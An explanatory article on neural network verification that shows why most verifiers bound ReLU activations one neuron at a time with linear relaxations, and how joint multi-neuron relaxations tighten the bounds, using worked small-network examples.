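# Why neural network verifiers approximate activations one neuron at a time, and what joint approximations change

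## Neural network verification and linear bounds on activations

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network has some property for every input in a region, not just for the inputs that were tested. The most studied property is the robustness of classifiers. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image. For example, Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, shows a photograph of a giant panda that a standard image classifier labels a goldfish after such a change. Running known attacks against a network will find some of these failures, but a network that withstands those attacks may still fail under a new one. A proof rules out all such failures within the region it covers.

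Most verifiers construct such proofs by replacing each non-linear function in the network with linear bounds, one neuron at a time. This keeps the computation manageable for networks with many thousands of neurons, but it discards information about how the neurons depend on one another, so verifiers fail to prove some true properties.

### Robustness as a minimisation problem

Let f be a classifier that computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score, and let v₀ be an input for which it picks class c. Allow every coordinate of v₀ to change by at most ε. The permitted inputs v then fill a box around v₀, and for each other class k the number to find is

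min over all v in the box of f_c(v) − f_k(v).

The difference between the two scores is the margin. If its minimum is positive for every k, no permitted change alters the label and the network is robust on the box. If the minimum is negative for some k, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) start from this formulation in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. It also covers properties other than robustness. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) consider any property that combines linear inequalities on the outputs with "and" and "or". They show how to append a few layers to the network so that a single output is positive exactly when the property holds. Verification then requires only the sign of that output's minimum.

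A feed-forward network computes its scores by alternating two kinds of step. An affine layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, and an activation function then acts on each of the resulting numbers separately. With y₀ = v for the input, layer i computes

xᵢ = Wᵢyᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, followed by yᵢ = σ(xᵢ),

and the last layer leaves out σ. The entries of xᵢ are the pre-activations of the neurons in that layer, the entries of yᵢ their post-activations. The commonest activation in this literature is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), σ(x) = max(0, x), which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. All the difficulty sits in σ; everything else in the network is linear.

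Some ReLUs behave as linear functions on the whole input box. Suppose a verifier has established that a neuron's pre-activation x lies between l and u for every input in the box. (Interval arithmetic gives crude bounds of this kind by setting each term of the weighted sum to its own smallest or largest value and adding them up, layer by layer.) If l ≥ 0, the neuron outputs x, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. In both cases it is linear and is called stable. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduced these terms and counted unstable neurons in classifiers of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Two of the networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each. The one trained to minimise a provable bound on the worst-case loss had about 121 ReLUs per image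 that were not provably stable, and exact verification took 3.5 seconds per image. The one trained on adversarial examples had 546 such ReLUs per image, and verification took 136 seconds.

Those times are now out of date. By 2026, researchers were adapting techniques that spread very large models over several processors to verify networks, as in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). But the counts are still a useful guide, because how hard a problem is likely to be depends much more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number of neurons.

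### Why exact answers are expensive

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property. It is complete if it also settles every property, given enough time. Completeness is possible in principle for ReLU networks because each unstable neuron has only two phases: it either outputs zero or passes its input on. Once the phase of every neuron is fixed, the network is a single linear function on the part of the box that produces those phases. As Ehlers (2017) points out in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But each unstable neuron doubles the number of possible phase combinations, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ linear cases. For 121 unstable neurons, that upper limit is more than 10³⁶.

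That count condemns only the naive method of trying every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave a reason to expect no method that is fast on all networks: the problem of finding a counterexample is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. The proof turns a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes all the clauses true at once. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace a negated variable r by 1 − r. One ReLU then evaluates a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃:

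1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 0 if all three entries are 0 and 1 otherwise. Adding up the results for k clauses gives k exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula, so whoever can decide whether the output reaches k can decide 3-SAT.

Network inputs are real numbers, so the proof must rule out values between 0 and 1. The check that Katz and colleagues added to do this does not work as first printed. An input of 0.5 passes it, and setting every variable to 0.5 makes every clause output 1, whatever the formula. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, identified problems in both halves of the proof, repaired them and confirmed the theorem. Bollig (2026) gives a tidy version of the missing check in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*. It requires ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5 to equal zero for every input r, which is true only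 when r is 0 or 1.

Restricting the architecture does not help much. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) establishes hardness for networks only four neurons wide with one input ranging over [0, 1]. Both that paper and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) also show that the verifier's question, whether a property holds for all inputs, is coNP-complete. In this counterpart to NP-completeness, "no" answers have short, easily checked certificates, here counterexamples, but not every "yes" answer is expected to have one. Sälzer and Lange note that a fixed limit on the number of ReLUs does make the problem easy, since the number of cases then stays bounded however large the rest of the network grows.

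*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that networks can remain hard to verify after small random noise is added to all their weights. In its construction, the gap between safe and unsafe networks grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and the noise almost never closes it. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed this way.

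These results all concern the worst case. Soltanalian states explicitly that his theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and often they are not. On the network with about 121 unstable ReLUs per image, the search by Tjeng and colleagues examined fewer than two cases per image on average, because it had a good way to rule out enormous numbers of cases at once.

### The triangle relaxation

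Verifiers can relax the problem by using a larger, simpler set that contains every combination of values the network can take on the box. Whatever holds throughout this set, called a relaxation, also holds for the network on the box. Most of these sets are convex, meaning that they contain the straight segment between any two of their points. The smallest convex set containing a given set is its convex hull, and a linear function has the same minimum over the hull as over the original set. The hull of all the combinations of values the network can take on the box would therefore give exact answers, but for the same reason we can't expect to compute it efficiently. Verifiers instead use hulls of small pieces of the network.

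The smallest piece is one ReLU. Take an unstable neuron with pre-activation x between l and u, where l < 0 < u, and post-activation y. The graph of y = max(0, x) over this interval consists of two segments, a flat one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising one from (0, 0) to (u, u). Its convex hull is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of the sides lie along the graph itself and give the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. The third side joins (l, 0) to (u, u), so it climbs by u over a horizontal distance of u − l, and the triangle lies below it. Altogether:

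- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

Ehlers put these inequalities to work in verification, and the usual name for them is the triangle relaxation.

Tjeng and colleagues describe an unstable ReLU exactly by adding a variable a that must be 0 or 1 (for the two phases) and requiring y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ ua and y ≤ x − l(1 − a). Suppose a can instead take any value between 0 and 1. Because l is negative, the last inequality is least restrictive when a is as small as possible, and y ≤ ua means a can be no smaller than y/u. Substituting y/u for a in the last inequality and solving for y gives the upper side of the triangle again. So a solver that starts from the exact description and drops the whole-number requirement uses the triangle.

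For the interval [−2, 2], the upper side is y ≤ 2(x + 2)/4, or y ≤ x/2 + 1. The triangle is exact at both ends of the interval, where x = −2 forces y = 0 and x = 2 forces y = 2. The slack is greatest at x = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to 1. In general, the slack at x = 0 is −lu/(u − l) and the area of the triangle is −lu/2, so the area here is 2. Tighter bounds on x reduce both. If the verifier could show that x never falls below −1, the slack would drop to 2/3 and the area to 1. A looser relaxation, which Bunel and colleagues describe for Reluplex, replaces the sloping upper side with the flat bound y ≤ u, which triples the area on [−2, 2].

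### Linear programs, and what a failed proof means

A linear program minimizes a linear function of several real variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Some algorithms solve any linear program in polynomial time, although Ehlers remarks that the older simplex algorithm, whose worst case is exponential, is often faster in practice. A ReLU network under the triangle relaxation can be written as a linear program. The variables are the inputs and all the pre- and post-activations, and the objective is the margin. The box gives inequalities on the inputs, each affine layer gives equations, each stable neuron gives one equation, and each unstable neuron gives three inequalities, one for each side of its triangle.

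Bunel and colleagues illustrate this with a small network. It has two inputs v₁ and v₂, each in [−2, 2], and two ReLU neurons with pre-activations x₁ = v₁ + v₂ and x₂ = −v₁ − v₂. The output is −y₁ − y₂, and the property to prove is that it always exceeds −5. The property is true because one neuron always outputs zero and the other at most 4, so the real minimum is −4. Interval arithmetic cannot prove this, because each post-activation lies in [0, 4] and adding up the two worst cases gives a lower bound of only −8. In the linear program, both pre-activations lie in [−4, 4], so the triangles give y₁ ≤ (x₁ + 4)/2 and y₂ ≤ (x₂ + 4)/2. Since x₂ = −x₁, these two upper bounds add up to 4, which proves that the output cannot fall below −4.

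Interval arithmetic failed to prove a true property in this example, but it could not have proved a false one. Any relaxation contains all the true values and some spurious ones, so its minimum is lower than or equal to the true minimum. If the relaxed minimum is positive, so is the true minimum, and the property holds. If the relaxed minimum is negative, either the network violates the property or the minimum sits at a combination of values that no input produces, such as x = 0 with y = 1 in the triangle above. The relaxed minimum alone does not distinguish these cases. A verifier that stops at this point is sound but incomplete, and how often it fails to decide whether a property holds depends on how much its relaxation adds to the true set.

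### Branch and bound

If the relaxation is inconclusive, a verifier can still reach a definite answer by splitting the problem. Branch and bound, the scheme that Bunel and colleagues used to unify earlier complete verifiers, keeps a list of subproblems that starts with only the original problem. At each step it takes a subproblem from the list and splits it, typically into the two phases of an unstable neuron, x ≤ 0 with y = 0 and x ≥ 0 with y = x. It can instead cut the input box in two, which works best when there are few inputs. It then uses a relaxation to compute a lower bound on the margin in each resulting case. If the bound is positive, the case and every combination of phases inside it need no further work; otherwise the case goes back on the list. The verifier also looks for actual inputs with a negative margin and stops if it finds one. In the worst case, splitting continues until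 no unstable neurons are left and the relaxation is exact.

With one split, even interval arithmetic can prove that the output of the small network above is at least −4. If x₁ ≤ 0, then y₁ = 0 and the output is at least −4. If x₁ ≥ 0, then x₂ ≤ 0, so y₂ = 0 and the output is again at least −4. The triangle relaxation needed no split, but it needed a linear program. The same tradeoff arises in larger verification problems, and Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, still describe it as the central difficulty. Tighter bounds shrink the search tree but take more computation at each node. Bunel and colleagues found the same tradeoff even without changing the relaxation. Recomputing l and u for every neuron after each split gives smaller triangles, but on some problems updating only some of the layers was sufficient, because the bounds did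 not tighten in proportion to the extra computation.

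## Why most methods bound each neuron separately

Most of the reasons for approximating activations one neuron at a time concern computing time. A verifier that uses branch and bound computes the same kinds of bounds repeatedly, so a relaxation must be quick to compute to be useful. There is also a geometric reason. If the only information available about a layer's pre-activations is an interval for each one, relaxing the neurons jointly is no tighter than relaxing them separately.

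### The joint hull is out of reach

The tightest convex relaxation of a layer would approximate all its ReLUs jointly. Let S be a convex set that contains every combination of values the network can produce up to that layer's pre-activations. Each of the 2ⁿ phase combinations of n unstable ReLUs corresponds to the part of S where the pre-activations have the matching signs. The relaxation is the convex hull of all these pieces. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) defines this hull but sets it aside as infeasible in practice, because it involves 2ⁿ pieces and the computation needed for each can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Convex hull algorithms often have to convert a list of a polyhedron's faces into a list of its corners, which can be far longer. For example, a box in 30 dimensions has 60 faces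 and more than a billion corners.

The convex hull of the whole network would be tighter still, but Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* that computing it is no easier than solving the original NP-hard problem.

The triangle relaxation, by contrast, needs three inequalities per unstable neuron. The 546 unstable ReLUs in one of Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifiers therefore need 1,638 inequalities, whereas the number of phase combinations has 165 digits. The whole linear program grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

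Some verifiers relax neurons in small groups, rather than one at a time or all together. But relaxing each neuron separately has the further advantage that a verifier can work without a linear programming solver.

### Two lines per neuron instead of a solver

The triangle has one upper side and two lower sides. Suppose the verifier keeps the upper side but replaces the two lower sides with a single line. Each post-activation y then lies between two linear functions of its own pre-activation x:

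αx + β ≤ y ≤ α′x + β′, for all x between l and u.

This is looser than the triangle, because one line cannot follow the ReLU around its corner at zero. In return, the verifier can bound any weighted sum c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ of a layer's post-activations by substitution, working backwards from the layer to the input. For an upper bound the steps are:

1. Replace each yⱼ with its upper line if its coefficient cⱼ is positive, and with its lower line if cⱼ is negative. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so either replacement can only raise the sum.
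2. The sum is now linear in the layer's pre-activations. Replace each of these with the affine formula that defines it in terms of the previous layer's post-activations. This step is exact.
3. Collect terms, so that each of those post-activations has a single coefficient, and go back to step 1.
4. When only inputs remain, set each input to whichever end of its interval makes the expression larger.

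For a lower bound, the verifier swaps the two lines in step 1 and the two ends in step 4. If the inputs fill a box of radius ε around v₀ and the last expression is a·v + d, then the upper bound from step 4 is a·v₀ + d + ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …). Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, derive similar closed formulas for regions that limit the change to the input in other ways, such as by its Euclidean length.

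Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe the procedure as solving a linear program by eliminating its variables one at a time, starting with those nearest the output. When one line bounds each activation from above and one from below, the sign of a variable's coefficient determines which of its two constraints matters at the optimum. According to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026), under mild conditions substitution returns the same bound as a standard solver on the linear program with two constraints per activation, and does so much more efficiently.

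If both lower sides of the triangle are kept, the sign of a coefficient no longer determines which constraint to substitute. Whether y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x is stronger depends on x, which depends on the rest of the network. Trying both would turn an expression with 100 negative coefficients into 2¹⁰⁰ expressions at a single layer. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the verifier DeepPoly, gives this kind of blow-up as the reason for allowing only one lower constraint per variable. DeepPoly keeps one lower and one upper linear constraint for each variable, so a network with n variables never produces more than 2n constraints.

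### What substitution preserves: an example

A small network from Singh, Ganvir and colleagues shows how substitution differs from interval arithmetic. They number all the values in one sequence, whether they are inputs, pre-activations or post-activations:

- inputs x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1]
- pre-activations x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂
- post-activations x₅ = max(0, x₃) and x₆ = max(0, x₄)
- x₇ = x₅ + 2x₆, a pre-activation in the next layer

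The task is to find an upper bound on x₇. The true maximum is 4, which the network reaches at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

Interval arithmetic puts x₃ and x₄ in [−2, 2], so x₅ and x₆ lie in [0, 2], and x₇ can be at most 2 + 2·2 = 6.

Substitution starts from the same intervals. The upper side of the triangle on [−2, 2] gives x₅ ≤ x₃/2 + 1 and x₆ ≤ x₄/2 + 1. Both coefficients in x₇ are positive, so the verifier uses both upper lines:

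x₇ ≤ (x₃/2 + 1) + 2(x₄/2 + 1) = 3 + x₃/2 + x₄.

Writing x₃ and x₄ in terms of the inputs turns this into

x₇ ≤ 3 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂) = 3 + 3x₁/2 − x₂/2,

and the right-hand side is largest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where it equals 5.

A verifier can relax neurons separately without treating them as independent. Interval arithmetic does treat them as independent. Its bound of 6 requires x₃ and x₄ to be 2 at the same time, which would need x₁ = 2. The substitution rules this out, although each of its lines involves only one neuron. If the verifier had stopped at 3 + x₃/2 + x₄ and inserted the intervals for x₃ and x₄, it would have got 6 again. The improvement to 5 comes entirely from the affine layer, where x₃ and x₄ become expressions in the same two inputs and part of the x₂ terms cancels.

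Readers can sometimes get this mistaken idea from the literature. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues write that the triangle relaxation ignores all dependencies between a pre-activation and the other neurons in its layer. That is true of the step that constructs the triangle, but their formula for the resulting relaxation intersects the triangles with the set S of values already known to be possible, and the affine equations are among the constraints that define S. Salman and colleagues are more careful. They explain that their framework for such relaxations accounts for correlations within a layer when it bounds later layers, but takes each neuron's l and u individually.

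The bound of 5 is still too high by 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the pre-activation x₃ is 0, so x₅ is 0, but its upper line allows it to be 1. Restoring the missing lower sides of the triangles doesn't help, because the upper bound uses only upper lines. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues report that the linear program with complete triangles also gives 5. An inequality that involves both x₅ and x₆ lowers the bound to 4.

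For an upper bound, the verifier uses the lower line of any neuron with a negative coefficient. The running example in the DeepPoly paper has the same two hidden neurons but also feeds them into x₅ − x₆. The verifier bounds this difference from above using the upper line for x₅ and the lower line for x₆, which here is x₆ ≥ 0. That gives x₅ − x₆ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is at most 2.

### The cost is a sequence of matrix products

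In a network with m layers of n neurons each, a verifier can bound all n pre-activations of one layer by carrying out the n substitutions together, with their coefficients stacked in an n × n matrix. Step 1 multiplies each entry by one of two slopes. Step 2 multiplies the matrix by the previous layer's weights, which takes about n³ operations with ordinary matrix multiplication. Bounding layer k means going back through k layers, which takes about kn³ operations.

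The lines for a neuron depend on its l and u, so the verifier must bound every layer before it can go past it. The total time is therefore proportional to 1 + 2 + … + m, which grows as m², whereas bounding only the last layer would take time linear in depth. Zhang and colleagues give the total as O(m²n³), and Kern and colleagues report that current bound propagation still grows quadratically with depth.

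*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which introduced Fast-Lin, compares the computation per layer to the matrix products in an ordinary forward pass. Passing n inputs through k layers at once also takes about kn³ operations. The paper reports that Fast-Lin is at least 100 times faster than methods based on linear programming, with bounds of similar quality. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that solving a linear program for every neuron was orders of magnitude slower than substitution. On one processor core, their method could certify a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute.

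These timings are from 2018, and the absolute numbers are out of date. In 2026 experiments by Kern and colleagues, plain bound propagation took a total of 6.7 seconds for 100 images on four processor cores. The network was a digit classifier with hidden layers of 1,568, 784 and 256 neurons and GELU activations, which are smooth functions similar to the ReLU.

Matrix products also suit graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many multiplications at once. The rest of the work parallelises just as well, because a verifier can choose the lines for one neuron without waiting for the others in its layer. A simplex solver, by contrast, moves from corner to corner of the feasible set, and each move depends on the one before. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, a presentation of the GPU verifier GPUPoly, reports that GPUPoly is as precise as DeepPoly and significantly faster on most networks. It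 notes an exception for networks trained on adversarial examples from projected gradient descent, a standard attack. It also identifies backward substitution as the part that takes the most computation.

A GPU can also process many input regions at once. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check networks meant to certify that a robot or vehicle stays within a safe set of states. The method extends the substitution to bound the network's gradients as well as its values, computes the bounds for batches of regions, and subdivides regions where the bounds are too loose. It verified larger networks than the leading methods based on logical solvers could handle.

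### Choosing the two lines

For ReLUs, the best-known verifiers of this kind from 2018 and 2019 differ mainly in the lower line. Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly all use the upper side of the triangle as their upper line. Any line y = αx with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound.

Fast-Lin and DeepZ make the lower line parallel to the upper one, with α = u/(u − l). The two lines then enclose a parallelogram of area −lu, twice the area of the triangle. Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). It also handles the S-shaped activations tanh and sigmoid, and its guarantees remain valid under floating-point rounding errors. On one network with 88,500 hidden units, Singh and colleagues reported 97% verification accuracy at ε = 0.1 and an average running time of 133 seconds.

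CROWN (Zhang et al., 2018) and DeepPoly let the two slopes differ. For each unstable neuron, they set α to 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area. On the interval [−1, 3], for example, the bound y ≥ x leaves an area of 2 and y ≥ 0 leaves 6, so both methods choose y ≥ x. The parallel line leaves 3, and the full triangle has an area of 1.5. On the larger ReLU networks tested in the CROWN paper, this choice increased the certified size of the allowed change by 19% to 26% over Fast-Lin and took roughly twice as long.

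Salman and colleagues worked through the different notations and concluded that Fast-Lin and DeepZ give numerically identical bounds, as do CROWN and DeepPoly. The published rules of CROWN and DeepPoly do differ when u = −l and the two areas are equal. CROWN then takes y ≥ x and DeepPoly takes y ≥ 0. Both hidden neurons of the example network happen to be in this position. The upper bound on x₇ does not depend on the lower lines, but the lower bound does:

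| Lower line | Expression after substitution | Lower bound on x₇ |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y ≥ x/2 | 3x₁/2 − x₂/2 | −2 |
| y ≥ x | 3x₁ − x₂ | −4 |

The true minimum is 0. On [−2, 2], all three lines leave the same area, 4, but give quite different bounds, so area is only a rough guide to the best line. Later verifiers tune the slopes to the property being verified.

Bounding neurons separately also makes it easier to support new activation functions, because each bounding line only has to stay above or below a function of one variable. S-shaped functions curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If the whole interval is positive, the straight line between the two ends of the graph lies below it and every tangent lies above it. If the interval contains zero, Zhang and colleagues draw the upper line from the left end of the graph so that it touches the curve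 on the positive side, and they find the point of contact by binary search. If that point would lie beyond the right end of the interval, they join the two ends instead.

Kern and colleagues have a method that works for activations for which nobody has worked out such rules. They fix a slope m and raise the line until no part of the graph is above it, which means setting its offset to the largest value of f(x) − mx on the interval. By their count, this replaces 1,340 lines of activation-specific code in α-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, with 154 lines.

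### Every neuron needs bounds of its own

Before a verifier can relax an unstable neuron, it must compute the lower and upper bounds, l and u, on the neuron's pre-activation. Finding each bound is itself a small verification problem, with the pre-activation as the objective and the earlier layers as the network. Salman and colleagues point out that a practical network may involve millions of these subproblems.

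Any extra time per bound is therefore multiplied by the number of bounds. The digit classifier with 546 unstable ReLUs per image has 4,804 ReLUs in total, so the verifier needs up to 9,608 bounds per image before it bounds the margins. A method that added a hundredth of a second to each would add about a minute and a half per image. Over 1,000 branch-and-bound cases, it would add more than a day if the verifier recomputed the bounds for every layer in each case, rather than for only some layers.

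The experiments of Salman and colleagues show how much computation this takes with a solver, even when the relaxation is only the triangle. They solved a linear program exactly for each neuron's lower and upper bounds, to get the best bounds the triangle allows. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years in total, spread over a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. The computation required limited their search for the smallest harmful change to an image to ten images from each dataset.

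Interval arithmetic takes much less computation than substitution because it calculates these bounds for each layer using only the previous layer's intervals. But wide intervals give large triangles, which give wider intervals in the next layer, so the errors build up with depth. Backward substitution is a compromise that has worked well in practice. The verifier α-β-CROWN, which combines this kind of bound propagation with branch and bound, won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year from 2021 to 2025, as Kern and colleagues note.

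### Over a box, the separate hulls are the joint hull

Salman and colleagues prove that if a verifier has only an interval for each pre-activation, no joint convex relaxation of a layer can be tighter than the neurons' separate relaxations taken together. The intervals confine the pre-activation vector to a box, and each vector in the box produces a post-activation vector. The convex hull of all these input-output pairs is exactly the set described by the neurons' individual hulls. For a layer of n unstable ReLUs, the 3n triangle inequalities are therefore already the best convex relaxation of the whole layer over the box.

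The reason is easiest to see with two neurons. In a box, each pre-activation can take any value in its interval regardless of the other, and each post-activation depends only on its own pre-activation. So every point on the first neuron's graph can occur together with every point on the second's. Let p be any point in the first neuron's triangle and q any point in the second's. Then p is a weighted average of points pᵢ on the first graph, with weights λᵢ, and q is a weighted average of points qⱼ on the second, with weights μⱼ. So (p, q) is the average of all the pairs (pᵢ, qⱼ) with weights λᵢμⱼ, which add up to 1. Since every such pair can occur, (p, q) belongs to the joint hull, and no valid joint inequality can exclude it.

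The proposition requires the layer to be non-interactive, which is Salman and colleagues' term for a layer where no input affects more than one output. Every activation that acts on each number separately meets this condition, including the ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh. So does max pooling, which replaces each group of values with its largest member, as long as the groups do not overlap. If they do overlap, one value can affect two outputs. Those outputs then cannot vary independently, so the argument above no longer works.

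The box matters just as much. In the example network, x₃ and x₄ each range over [−2, 2], but because x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], |x₃| + |x₄| never exceeds 2. The reachable pairs (x₃, x₄) therefore form a diamond with half the box's area. The bound of 5 comes from the combination x₃ = 0, x₄ = 2, x₅ = 1 and x₆ = 2. This is the average of two cases in the box with exact activation values, one at (x₃, x₄) = (2, 2) and the other at (−2, 2), but both lie outside the diamond.

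The affine equations contain this information, but the verifier applies them only after taking the hull over the square. Averaging the two impossible cases gives x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 2, which the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 really do produce, so the equations cannot rule out the average. Restricting the pre-activations to the diamond before taking the hull would exclude the combination, but the verifier would need constraints on several pre-activations at once, such as x₃ + x₄ ≤ 2. Finding each constraint by substitution takes another pass back through the network, and the verifier must also compute the joint hull.

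## What separate bounds lose

In the example network, separate bounds prove only that x₇ ≤ 5, although its true maximum is 4. The bound is loose because, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the relaxation allows x₅ to be as large as 1 when its actual value is 0.

The upper line for x₅ leaves that room because it must be valid for every x₃ between −2 and 2. x₃ reaches these limits at the inputs (−1, −1) and (1, 1), while x₄ reaches its limits at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). As Roth explains, the verifier uses a separate worst-case perturbation for each neuron. It then allows the worst cases to occur together, so x₆ takes its largest value while x₅ has its largest error.

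### The missing inequality

For a pre-activation t between −2 and 2, the upper side of the triangle exceeds the true value max(0, t) by 1 − |t|/2, which is zero only at t = −2 and t = 2. Both hidden neurons therefore have zero gap at once only when the pair (x₃, x₄) is at a corner of its box, such as (2, 2). The network reaches none of the corners, so x₅ + x₆ always stays below the limit that the two lines allow by some margin.

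The size of that margin follows from the identity 2·max(0, t) − t = |t|. (If t is positive, the left side is 2t − t; if t is negative, it is 0 − t.) Applying it to both neurons and adding the results gives

2x₅ + 2x₆ − x₃ − x₄ = |x₃| + |x₄|.

The right-hand side is |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, which equals twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂| and so never exceeds 2. This is the diamond of reachable pairs. It yields the inequality that Singh and colleagues add to the relaxation:

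2x₅ + 2x₆ − x₃ − x₄ ≤ 2.

Since x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁, this simplifies to x₅ + x₆ ≤ 1 + x₁. Therefore

x₇ = (x₅ + x₆) + x₆ ≤ 1 + x₁ + x₆ ≤ 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

The whole gain comes from using the fact that the pre-activations fill a diamond rather than a box. With only the box, the same steps give an inequality whose right-hand side is 4, because |x₃| + |x₄| can be that large there. This inequality adds nothing to the triangles, whose upper sides give 2x₅ − x₃ ≤ 2 and 2x₆ − x₄ ≤ 2, which sum to it.

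The joint inequality doesn't make the linear program larger. Both x₆ and x₆ − x₄ are at least 0, so their sum, 2x₆ − x₄, is too. Dropping this sum from the joint inequality leaves 2x₅ − x₃ ≤ 2, the upper side of the first triangle. The upper side of the second triangle follows in the same way, so five inequalities replace six. The extra work is in finding the diamond and computing the joint hull.

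The original paper's presentation of this example contains two small errors. Singh and colleagues verify that x₉ ≤ 4, where x₉ = max(0, x₇) is an output of the network and equals x₇ because x₇ is never negative. A figure caption gives the property as x₉ ≤ 2, which is false. The text also lists x₃ − x₄ ≤ −2 as a side of the diamond, but the right-hand side should be 2. Because x₃ − x₄ = 2x₂, the printed inequality would exclude every input except those with x₂ = −1.

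### From square to triangle

The next layer depends only on the pair (x₅, x₆), so the three bounds on x₇ can be read off the set of pairs that each method allows:

| Method | Allowed pairs (x₅, x₆), both at least 0 | Area | Largest x₅ + 2x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | x₅ ≤ 2, x₆ ≤ 2 | 4 | 6, at (2, 2) |
| Separate triangles | x₅ ≤ 2, x₆ ≤ 2, x₅ + x₆ ≤ 3 | 3.5 | 5, at (1, 2) |
| Joint inequality | x₅ + x₆ ≤ 2 | 2 | 4, at (0, 2) |

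With the affine equations, the separate triangles cut one corner off the square, but most of the spurious pairs remain. The joint inequality removes all of them, because the network produces every pair with x₅ + x₆ ≤ 2.

In other networks, the reachable pairs fill even less of the box. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1. The output is always 0. The two pre-activations are equal, so the reachable pairs lie on a diagonal of the box. At x = 0, separate triangles allow one neuron to output 1/2 while the other outputs 0. This gives bounds of −1/2 and 1/2 on the difference, whereas a joint relaxation gives exactly 0.

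A verifier can also lose precision with only one unstable neuron. A network can compute the larger of two numbers p and q as q + max(0, p − q). If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the triangle gives max(0, p − q) ≤ (p − q + 1)/2. The upper bound on the output is then (p + q + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. The verifier does not account for a dependency between the unstable neuron and q, namely that p − q cannot be large when q is large.

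With more neurons, the box can fit the reachable set very poorly. Suppose each of n neurons takes its own input as its pre-activation, and the input region limits the total change so that |t₁| + … + |tₙ| ≤ r. Each pre-activation ranges over [−r, r], but together they fill only 1/n! of the box's volume, which is half for two neurons and less than one part in three million for ten. By the identity above, the terms 2·max(0, tᵢ) − tᵢ add up to at most r, whereas the triangles only limit their sum to nr. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) explain in *PRIMA* that, in general, separate relaxation produces a product of one shape per neuron, and its excess over the joint hull can be exponential in the number of neurons.

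### Three sources of looseness

Salman and colleagues identify three sources of looseness in verifiers that use separate bounds: relaxing each layer over a box, computing bounds recursively, and relaxing unstable neurons at all. Joint relaxation directly addresses the first by keeping constraints that link the pre-activations. It helps less with the other two.

Recursive bounds pass the error in one layer on to the next. Suppose the example network also had a neuron with pre-activation x₇ − 4.5. Its true range is −4.5 to −0.5, so the neuron always outputs 0. With only the separate bound x₇ ≤ 5, a verifier must allow pre-activations up to 0.5, so it treats the neuron as unstable and relaxes it with a triangle. The triangle allows outputs of up to 0.45 at pre-activations where the true output is 0. With the joint bound x₇ ≤ 4, the neuron is stable and needs no relaxation.

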